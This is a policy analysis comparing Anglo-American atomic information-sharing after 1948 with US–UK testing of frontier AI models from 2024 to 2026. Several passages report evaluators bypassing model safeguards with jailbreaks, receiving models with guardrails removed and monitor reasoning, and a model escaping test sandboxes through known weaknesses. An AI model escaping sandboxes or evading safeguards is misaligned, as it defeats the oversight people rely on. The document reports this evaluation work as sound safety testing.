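| Who decides | The Committee agrees the area; the country holding the information clears each topic | Both governments decide what is needed for defence planning and similar purposes; the supplier decides on weapon design after consulting the recipient |
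| What qualifies a recipient | Being one of the three partners; current usability for the Dominions | Contributing to mutual defence; for weapon design, substantial progress as well |
| How it ends | No term and no procedure | By joint agreement; either country can end the information article on a year's notice, after ten years or at the end of any later five-year term |
| Onward disclosure | Prior consultation | The supplier's permission, or word that it has already given the same information to that country |

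The partners had avoided United Nations registration in 1948, but Britain registered the new agreement in March 1959, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959). The legal basis was also much clearer after 1958, because Congress had clearly meant the Commission to discuss weapons with Britain. Under the modus vivendi, Gordon Dean could doubt whether the law permitted the exchange his Commission was running.

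More senior US officials also decided what to share. In 1948 Fisk had settled the plutonium question himself. Ten years later the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission jointly proposed the scope of the first weapons exchange and asked Eisenhower to make the required finding, as the Commission's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* recounts. The scientists then had clear authority to discuss a whole group of designs.

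But each government would share only what it judged would not pose an unreasonable risk to its own security, so the United States could still restrict the flow by approving less information. The notice period gave Britain limited protection, because the United States could share less without giving notice. It did slow a formal withdrawal, and since the first term lasted ten years, neither country could end the information article by itself before August 1968.

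The rule on onward disclosure became stricter but narrower. Each country now needed permission to pass on information the other had supplied, but it no longer had to consult anyone before disclosing its own secrets. The supplier could also specify which categories of people in the recipient country could see its information.

Exchanges under the informal 1948 arrangement began within weeks of the Blair House meeting, whereas more than four years passed between Eisenhower's 1953 policy paper and the first discussion of weapon designs. The later arrangement, however, lasted far longer.

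### Canada after the substantial-progress test

Canada had been a full party to the modus vivendi, but it had no weapons programme, so it did not qualify for the most sensitive exchange under the substantial-progress test.

Canada's new agreement with the United States of 22 May 1959 follows much of the British text (Government of Canada, 1959). It covers defence plans, training, enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors, but has no paragraph on improving the recipient's weapon designs. The United States would supply some non-nuclear parts of weapon systems to help Canadian forces train and prepare, but no parts of the weapons themselves.

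The Canadians may not have minded this much, since in 1949 they had asked for full cooperation in everything except weapons, but they lost their special place. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Opposes Atom Data Exchange* (1959) reports that the United States made agreements that year with seven allies, including Canada, West Germany and Turkey. Britain could not supply what the United States did not share, because it needed American permission to give Canada any American information that Canada did not already have.

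A substantial-progress test tends to reward the ally that has built the most and exclude one that has held back, even if both are equally trustworthy. If governments applied such a test to AI evaluations, an ally with a large testing institute could receive elicitation methods that a smaller institute might need more.

### Renewals and the 2024 amendment

Britain and the United States have amended the agreement repeatedly since 1958. In May 1959 they added Article III bis, on transferring nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. This article had an expiry date, which the governments kept extending, most recently by ten years at a time. In 2014 they did so by changing "2014" to "2024" in the text (UK Government, 2015).

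In July 2024 they removed the expiry date altogether. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says this made the whole agreement "enduring". The change mattered for materials and equipment, but the original article on exchanging information had never had an expiry date.

Seven British MPs asked for a debate because they thought the extension violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The Ministry of Defence maintained that the cooperation complied with the treaty because neither country transfers nuclear weapons under the agreement. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Lord Fox asked why the governments had not made the changes ten years earlier, and an official replied that many of them were "more about housekeeping". The amendment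 took effect on 14 November 2024.

One of these changes filled a gap left in 1948. Under the UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), if the agreement ends, each country must keep protecting what it has received and following the rules on passing it to others. The two governments also agreed to settle disagreements by "mutual consultations", with no outside procedure. A British government that thinks the Americans are withholding information can therefore do little more than raise the matter with Washington, as Attlee did in 1946.

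## US and UK joint testing of AI models, April 2024 to May 2026

Britain and the United States agreed to test AI models together under an arrangement much closer in form to the modus vivendi than to the 1958 agreement. Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. It needed no new law, and the partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The governments had announced the institutes five months earlier.

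### The memorandum of April 2024

The UK government published a summary of the terms in *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the underlying methods and infrastructure. They planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and explore exchanging staff. They would also share information "across the breadth of their activities", but "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Donelan repeated these terms to MPs two weeks later, in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), and said the institutes were already aligning their methods.

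Governments usually write "intend" when they do not want to create legal obligations, so either side could probably have stopped sharing without breaking a treaty, as in 1948. The summary lists no subjects, so the promise is about as broad as the "full and effective cooperation" of November 1945. The reference to national law resembles paragraph 6 of the modus vivendi, but the reference to contracts was new. No American law restricted a model's test scores as the 1946 Act had restricted data on plutonium, but the models belonged to companies, and the institutes could test them before release only on terms the companies accepted.

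In an early exchange, the UK institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and shared its results with the US institute. Anthropic disclosed this in an addendum that it attached on 20 June to its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the disclosure. The post's writer suspected that the British testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal.

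The US institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August. Britain had therefore given the Americans results on an American model before they had a public agreement to test one. This was roughly the reverse of the position in 1948. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major models from each company before and after release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute".

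### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes ran their promised joint test of a public model with Singapore's institute that autumn, NIST reported. Two other joint tests were more demanding because they involved models not yet released: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December.

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two staffs worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. According to their technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried the model on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that might be hiding what the model could do. They adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, a process called elicitation, and then ran the full set. They had limited time for elicitation and expected ordinary users to find further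 ways of improving the model's performance.

The joint US and UK tests of Sonnet covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 tests covered the same areas except safeguards. The main scores are below, each with the best result from an older model.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
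| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model looked alarming, and many of the gaps were small. Sonnet fell short by one challenge out of forty on the American cyber test. For biology, the US institute used a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Without special software, both models did worse than human experts on most of the set. With tools for handling DNA sequences, Sonnet beat the experts on the sequence questions.

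The o1 results show how much an ally can miss if it receives only headline scores. NIST's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives the British apprentice-level score as 36%, ten points behind the best older model. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, which ties with that model. The lower figure may be a copying error, since Sonnet had scored exactly 36% the month before. The American figure of 45% counts a challenge as solved if o1 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The average on single attempts was 35%.

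Sonnet's 36% was the highest apprentice-level score the UK institute published in November, but in December the best of the older models, a group that included Sonnet, reached 46% on a suite of the same size. The institute may have changed its software, its scoring or the set of models it ran, and readers cannot tell which from the percentages.

The institutes had particular trouble eliciting o1's abilities because the early version they received often failed to use its tools properly or format its answers. Staff added simple ways for it to recover from errors and reran all the tests, but the UK institute said it still could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time available.

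Both companies received initial findings before they released their models. The institutes published the Sonnet report four weeks after that model's release and the o1 report about two weeks after o1's. In both reports, the UK institute withheld its biology results, saying it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". Neither institute said whether the US side had seen those results, though the two would have found it hard to work together on interpretation without some discussion of them.

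The American institute could publish more freely partly because it relied on public tests, with cyber challenges and biology questions that anyone could already download. The British had written 32 of their 47 cyber challenges themselves, and publishing those would have spoiled them as tests. On safeguards, the American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British used private ones as well. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both teams could usually bypass the safeguards they tested.

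Within the US government, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's attempts, and experts from two other agencies helped with biology. The institutes stated in both reports that nobody should take the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate for release.

### New remits and closer access in 2025

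The American institute's remit changed when both institutes were renamed in 2025. NIST had described the old institute's task as helping safe AI innovation in the United States "and around the world". According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI was to work with leading American developers under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to protect the private sector from security risks. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with developers more broadly, as intended to help companies secure their systems and to give "governments", in the plural, a better understanding of AI's risks.

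In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described security testing that went much deeper than the work of 2024. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that each institute, under its own agreement, tested several versions of the company's software for detecting jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with details of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from its detection software. The teams talked daily during critical phases.

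OpenAI gave the institutes different jobs. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a session. CAISI reported them at once, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI worked from May to August on safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

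NIST wrote that CAISI had completed its research "in partnership with" AISI, and AISI also praised the collaboration. But the exchanges these accounts describe in detail are between an institute and a company. Neither the two companies nor the two institutes mentioned one institute sending the other a vulnerability report. Telling the company first made sense, but in 2025 the institutes seem to have worked more closely with the companies than with each other. Outsiders cannot tell how much either institute learned from the other's private findings.

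A week after the companies' announcements, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house. The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, lists AI alongside nuclear energy and quantum technology under the heading "Areas of Cooperation", a phrase familiar from the drafting of the 1948 agreement. CAISI and AISI would work on measurement and standards, improve "understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" and exchange staff. The governments did not repeat the 2024 promise to share information across the institutes' activities, but they said they did not intend to alter existing agreements.

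The 2025 deal was explicitly not legally binding. Either government could leave by giving written notice, which would take effect after 180 days if the two could not agree on a date. The deal itself would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. Its text therefore linked technology to trade, whereas American officials in the 1940s had tried to keep Marshall aid separate from uranium.

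### What AISI learned about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. AISI published its own results on the model's cyber abilities on 13 April (MLex, *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack,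 which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because the practice network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site, but it got stuck on the site's ordinary computer network, so it was not really tested against the industrial equipment. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and performance was still improving at that limit.

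AISI had probably tested an early version before the announcement. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had given a pre-release snapshot to outside partners for cyber testing. Without naming the tester, it reported results very like AISI's, with a first complete attack on a private corporate network and a failure on an industrial one. The card also covers attempts to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model was good at escaping through known weaknesses but found no new way out of a sandbox that was properly configured and up to date. AISI's post does not mention these sandbox tests. If AISI ran them, it was Anthropic that chose to publish the results.

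Anthropic added that outside groups, including government organisations, had examined the model for other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control. AISI's April post covered only cyberattacks.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed that AISI had tested the model and had already acted on its findings. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies that journalists asked elsewhere in Europe, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. AISI's post was useful to these agencies, but they received it at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

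The April result also dated quickly. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). An ally still relying on the April result would have believed that no model could get through the industrial site. AISI also had to revise its estimates of the general trend. In November 2025 it thought that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that pace too, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains. The uranium partners of 1948 could manage with quarterly figures, but evaluators who exchanged results every quarter would often be discussing superseded models.

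### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated those agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. No federal law required any of the five companies to submit a model. OpenAI called its agreement voluntary, and CAISI also described the product improvements it hoped would result as voluntary.

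NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI may test models before and after release and do related research. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers learn more from these versions, but sharing them is more dangerous. By the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

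Officials from other parts of the US government can take part in the tests. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies who regularly give feedback on the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret knowledge, such as how a hostile state breaks into networks or which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Findings that reveal such knowledge would presumably be classified too, so a British evaluator would need American clearance as well as the company's permission to see them.

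NIST wrote that the agreements support information-sharing and "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities and the state of international competition, evidently meaning the US government. It did not mention Britain or any other ally, whereas in August 2024 it had named the UK institute as a partner. The omission is weak evidence of a change in practice, because a press release of a few paragraphs leaves out most of a contract, but it does suggest that CAISI no longer wanted to advertise sharing with allies.

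### Permission to share a result

No public description of these agreements mentions a right for an institute to pass a company's results to an allied government. The closest they come is the 2024 plan for the institutes to give the companies joint feedback. The governments' own memorandum does not give the institutes a right to share results either, because it made sharing subject to contracts. Those contracts may well contain unannounced permissions. Anthropic and OpenAI must have accepted some sharing in 2024, since the institutes could hardly have published joint reports otherwise, but a company that agrees to one joint test has not necessarily agreed to the next.

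An institute owns part of what it would share. AISI built The Last Ones and wrote most of its cyber challenges, and it could give these to CAISI, along with its testing software and general methods, without asking Anthropic. The company owns the model, the versions without safeguards and the internal documents that made the 2025 tests productive. AISI thanked both companies for the "in-depth model access necessary" for the work.

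A test result usually combines the tester's own findings with the developer's confidential information. If AISI found a way past OpenAI's monitoring system after reading confidential papers on how the system works, a useful account of the weakness would reveal some of the design. CAISI, AISI's closest partner, has its own agreement with OpenAI, but that agreement may not cover those papers, so AISI might have to ask OpenAI before explaining the finding to CAISI. CAISI has also evaluated models that the public has never seen, and it might need a developer's consent before telling an ally that such a model exists.

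In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission could approve an answer to a British question by itself. An American official who wants to help AISI today may also have to persuade a company that has customers and competitors to consider and no treaty obligations to Britain. A British official who wants to help Washington may face the same problem. The British government has a direct agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which may lead to a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. It too is voluntary and not legally binding, and it gives Britain no obvious right to send what it learns to Washington.

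One advantage of separate agreements for the alliance is that, while both institutes can test the same model, each can ask the company for whatever the other is not free to share. Each can also check the other's conclusions with its own tests, as British and American scientists did with the debris of the Soviet bomb. This depends on the company giving both institutes access. In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

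## The 2026 US request to test models before Britain, and its reversal

By the time Anthropic left AISI out of its testing in September 2026, the White House had spent the summer taking more control over who could use new American models. It began with an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June, a month after CAISI announced its new agreements with developers.

### The June order

Trump gave several departments sixty days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments had the same sixty days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether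 a model it was working on qualified, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

The government would have access for up to thirty days before the developer released the model to trusted partners, and everyone else would get it later. Trump did not define a trusted partner or mention allied governments. Early access was meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the examples of infrastructure elsewhere in the order are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An American official could have read the order as including AISI among the partners, which would have to wait until US agencies had had their access, or as not covering it at all.

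Trump also ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but pointed out that it set up a government-managed review before release.

The order also affected how much outsiders could expect to learn from American tests. It did not mention CAISI or stop it from publishing results. But the cyber assessments that determined a model's status would come from the classified process, and officials would share them with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments were in charge, while NIST, CAISI's parent body, had only a consulting role. In 2024 the American institute had published its cyber scores alongside Britain's. Under the order, some of the most important American cyber results would start out classified, and an ally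 would learn them only if US officials chose to share them.

### Control over access during the summer

In mid-June, before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. The controls essentially banned foreign users, ITPro reported, and Anthropic took both models offline. The department later lifted the restrictions.

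According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, and that it had used that access to identify risks. A peer replied that Trump had given Anthropic less than ninety minutes to act.

OpenAI came under similar pressure later that month. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved them one by one, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access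 to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC's story as carried by ChinaTechNews. The two statements are compatible, because a government can leave a company free to release a model while deciding who receives it first.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but would not describe it, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework's benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

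The next day the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, met representatives of more than ten companies. Officials told them that the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Gao writes that the White House would give details only to the companies at the meeting, and that some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

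An allied government therefore had little information beyond the June order. It could not look up which models the framework covered, when the thirty days started, or whether a foreign testing institute could be a trusted partner. Competing companies, however, had seen a draft of rules that could determine when AISI received a model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. It gave the model only to approved American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the Financial Times then reported that American testers had received the model before release and AISI had not.

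The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the story. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also run the August meeting. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

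A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", which the official said "has been our policy" each time a new frontier model appears. Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

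Neither company explained itself in public. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which wrote that the company appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kommersant, citing Politico, wrote that the companies did not object.

The date of the White House's request is less clear. Kommersant dates it to late September and says that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 afterwards. That sequence cannot be right, because Anthropic had launched the model without AISI more than three weeks before Politico's story. Either the request was older than the report, or Anthropic was already following the administration's wishes about access. The official's claim that this "has been" the policy for every new model fits both explanations.

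AISI's experience with OpenAI that month complicates the claim. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as "critical". The Americans may have finished testing Astra by then, in which case the policy really was about who went first. Or they may have applied it less evenly than the official suggested.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to these launches and says Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. But Kelly's headline is only that the companies "could" withhold models, and neither company answered his questions. Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is known to have missed.

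| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and Fable | By mid-June | Yes, according to a minister |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Probably not, but Anthropic did not confirm it |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |

The British government reacted mildly in public. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the missing Anthropic model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it might also help to keep people safer. He added that he had given Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report, also quotes the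 Cabinet Office as saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and had just tested Astra. Henry de Zoete, an AISI director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The British had good reason to be polite because AISI needed the goodwill of both the companies and the White House to get access to the next model. Burnham also met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico published its story.

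### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with the White House. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

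Reuters reported no conditions and did not say whether US agencies would still test each model first, which had been the purpose of the September request. "Early access" could mean that AISI would test at the same time as the Americans, or after them but before public release. Permission to share did not oblige a company to do so. The reports named no model that AISI would now receive, so they did not show that it had resumed testing.

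Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Telegraph listed Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could access again. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind is an awkward case for a policy based on nationality, because its parent company is American but its headquarters are in London.

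According to the Telegraph, Narayan won the reversal by lobbying behind the scenes. This is plausible, and there is no other account of the cause, but the story flatters a minister who was due to give a speech on AI security the next morning. Reuters described the change as part of a softer American position on international AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Neither account explains what the British offered, if anything, or why the White House found their arguments more convincing in October than in September.

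The two governments still disagreed about regulation. Trump had recently presided as AI companies signed a self-regulation accord, while Burnham had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international standards. Narayan planned to say in his speech that the leading developers must strengthen their security and could not regulate themselves. The White House had evidently not made British support for its approach a condition of access.

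On 30 November, AISI posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

### How an informal request was enough

The United States broke no treaty in September, because it had none with Britain on testing AI models. The memorandum of April 2024 and the technology deal of September 2025 recorded what the two governments intended their institutes to do together. Neither gave AISI a right to models that belonged to American companies. The United States did not withdraw from the 2025 deal, so it owed Britain no notice, and it spoke to the companies instead.

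AISI had no legal power to require access to models. Developers had let it test their models voluntarily since 2023, so Anthropic could withhold a model from it without breaking British law or giving a reason. Bloomberg called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but its money and expertise were of little use for testing a model it could not run.

The companies were formally free to refuse the White House too. Journalists have described what happened in September as both a request and an order. Reuters used "requested", which fits the June order better because Trump had disclaimed any power to require approval. But Anthropic had learned from the export controls in June how quickly the government could take its models off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the August framework was a system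 of "soft compliance". She argued that once the White House decided a model threatened national security, its developer had no room to refuse. Five Democratic senators had complained about the same uncertainty before the August meeting, and asked for the standards the government was using and its grounds for the controls on Anthropic.

A British law requiring developers to submit their models would probably have helped less than it seems. It could have compelled a reluctant company that wanted to sell in Britain. But if Washington had forbidden the company to share the model, the company would have had to break one country's rules or delay its British launch. The law would at least have forced Washington to issue a formal prohibition, which is harder to keep quiet than a request.

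The White House revoked the sharing by stopping the supply of new models, but it could not take back what AISI had learned from testing Mythos and Fable, and AISI kept its own tests and methods. The reversal, as informal as the original request, let the companies share with Britain again, but the same officials could withdraw that permission with another request.

The closest atomic parallel is the period from 1946 to 1948, but the differences are large. Britain waited more than two years after the war for the limited exchange of January 1948, with an Act of Congress in the way and uranium to bargain with. In 2026, 17 days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, and less than six weeks between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reversal. The 2026 restriction was a request to companies, not a statute, so the officials who had made it could tell the companies to go ahead without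 waiting for a legislature. It also concerned access to models more than finished results, and there was no report that CAISI had stopped sharing its findings with AISI.

### The arguments over who should test first

The American case for going first is strongest when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Each additional group with early access is another place the model's findings could leak from. A short head start would let American agencies look for and repair flaws in their own systems before more people could exploit them. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate repairs, which could have used that time. American testers can also draw on classified knowledge of foreign hackers, which may help them recognise a danger that others would miss.

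The official's other reason, that the companies are American, is weaker. It explains why Washington could make the request but does not show that AISI was a security risk. In the comments Politico quoted, the official did not accuse the institute of leaking anything. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the companies' own security was not good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Irving may be sympathetic to AISI because he worked there, but if he is right, a thief would have a better chance of stealing a model from its developer than from a British tester who uses it under supervision.

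The case against delay is that Britain faces many of the same attackers and runs much of the same software. If a company releases a model before AISI has tested it, British officials start work on it on the same day as criminals do. A month is also long enough for test results to change considerably, as AISI's did for Mythos Preview that spring, when a newer version got through an industrial site that the first had failed to get through.

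Security specialists made a related argument against the summer's export controls, saying that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They were talking about organisations that wanted to use the models, but a testing institute also helps defenders by telling them what to prepare for. The first Mythos model had already led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared an attack on the global financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it serious enough for "all the finance ministers". An attack on a British bank through a flaw that American testers had found first would soon affect other countries.

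Not testing Mythos 5.1 before release was less dangerous for Britain than not testing a model on general release, because Anthropic gave it only to approved American organisations. British attackers could not easily get it, though British defenders could not use it either. If AISI did not test the models launched on 22 September before their release, the risk to Britain from those models would have been greater.

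Washington also loses by excluding AISI. In 2024 the US and British institutes tested the same unreleased models and found different things, partly because they used different tasks. If the British team starts only after the Americans have finished, it can still catch their mistakes, but the developer has less time to fix the problems the British team finds.

A head start for urgent repairs seems reasonable if it is short and the ally knows when it will end. The September request, as reported, had no end date other than the completion of American testing, and the framework that might have set one had not been published. The Americans could also have tested alongside AISI, as they had in 2024, and asked it to keep any software flaws confidential until they had repaired their own systems.

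## Sharing with Canada and the wider evaluation network

Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported Washington's change of mind. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, was visiting London that day, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Both countries also belong to a ten-member network of government bodies that test AI. A finding that AISI could send to Canada in confidence might be unsuitable to share with the whole network.

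### The UK–Canada partnership, 2024 and 2026

The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) dates the start of the partnership to 20 May 2024, before Canada had opened a testing institute. Michelle Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's science minister, agreed to create "pathways for the sharing of expertise" on testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* also covers secondments, shared computing power and work towards a memorandum of understanding. The ministers did not mention sharing evaluation results.

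The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the terms, separating what the governments will do from what they are only "exploring".

| | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing knowledge | Pathways for sharing expertise | Firm: regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods |
| Sensitive reports | Not mentioned | Firm: better information-sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels" |
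| Standards | Regular exchange of information | Firm: joint work on compatible security standards |
| Staff | Measures to help with exchanges and secondments | Exploratory |
| Coordinated evaluations | Not mentioned | Exploratory |
| Computing power | British priority access, shared for joint research | Not mentioned |

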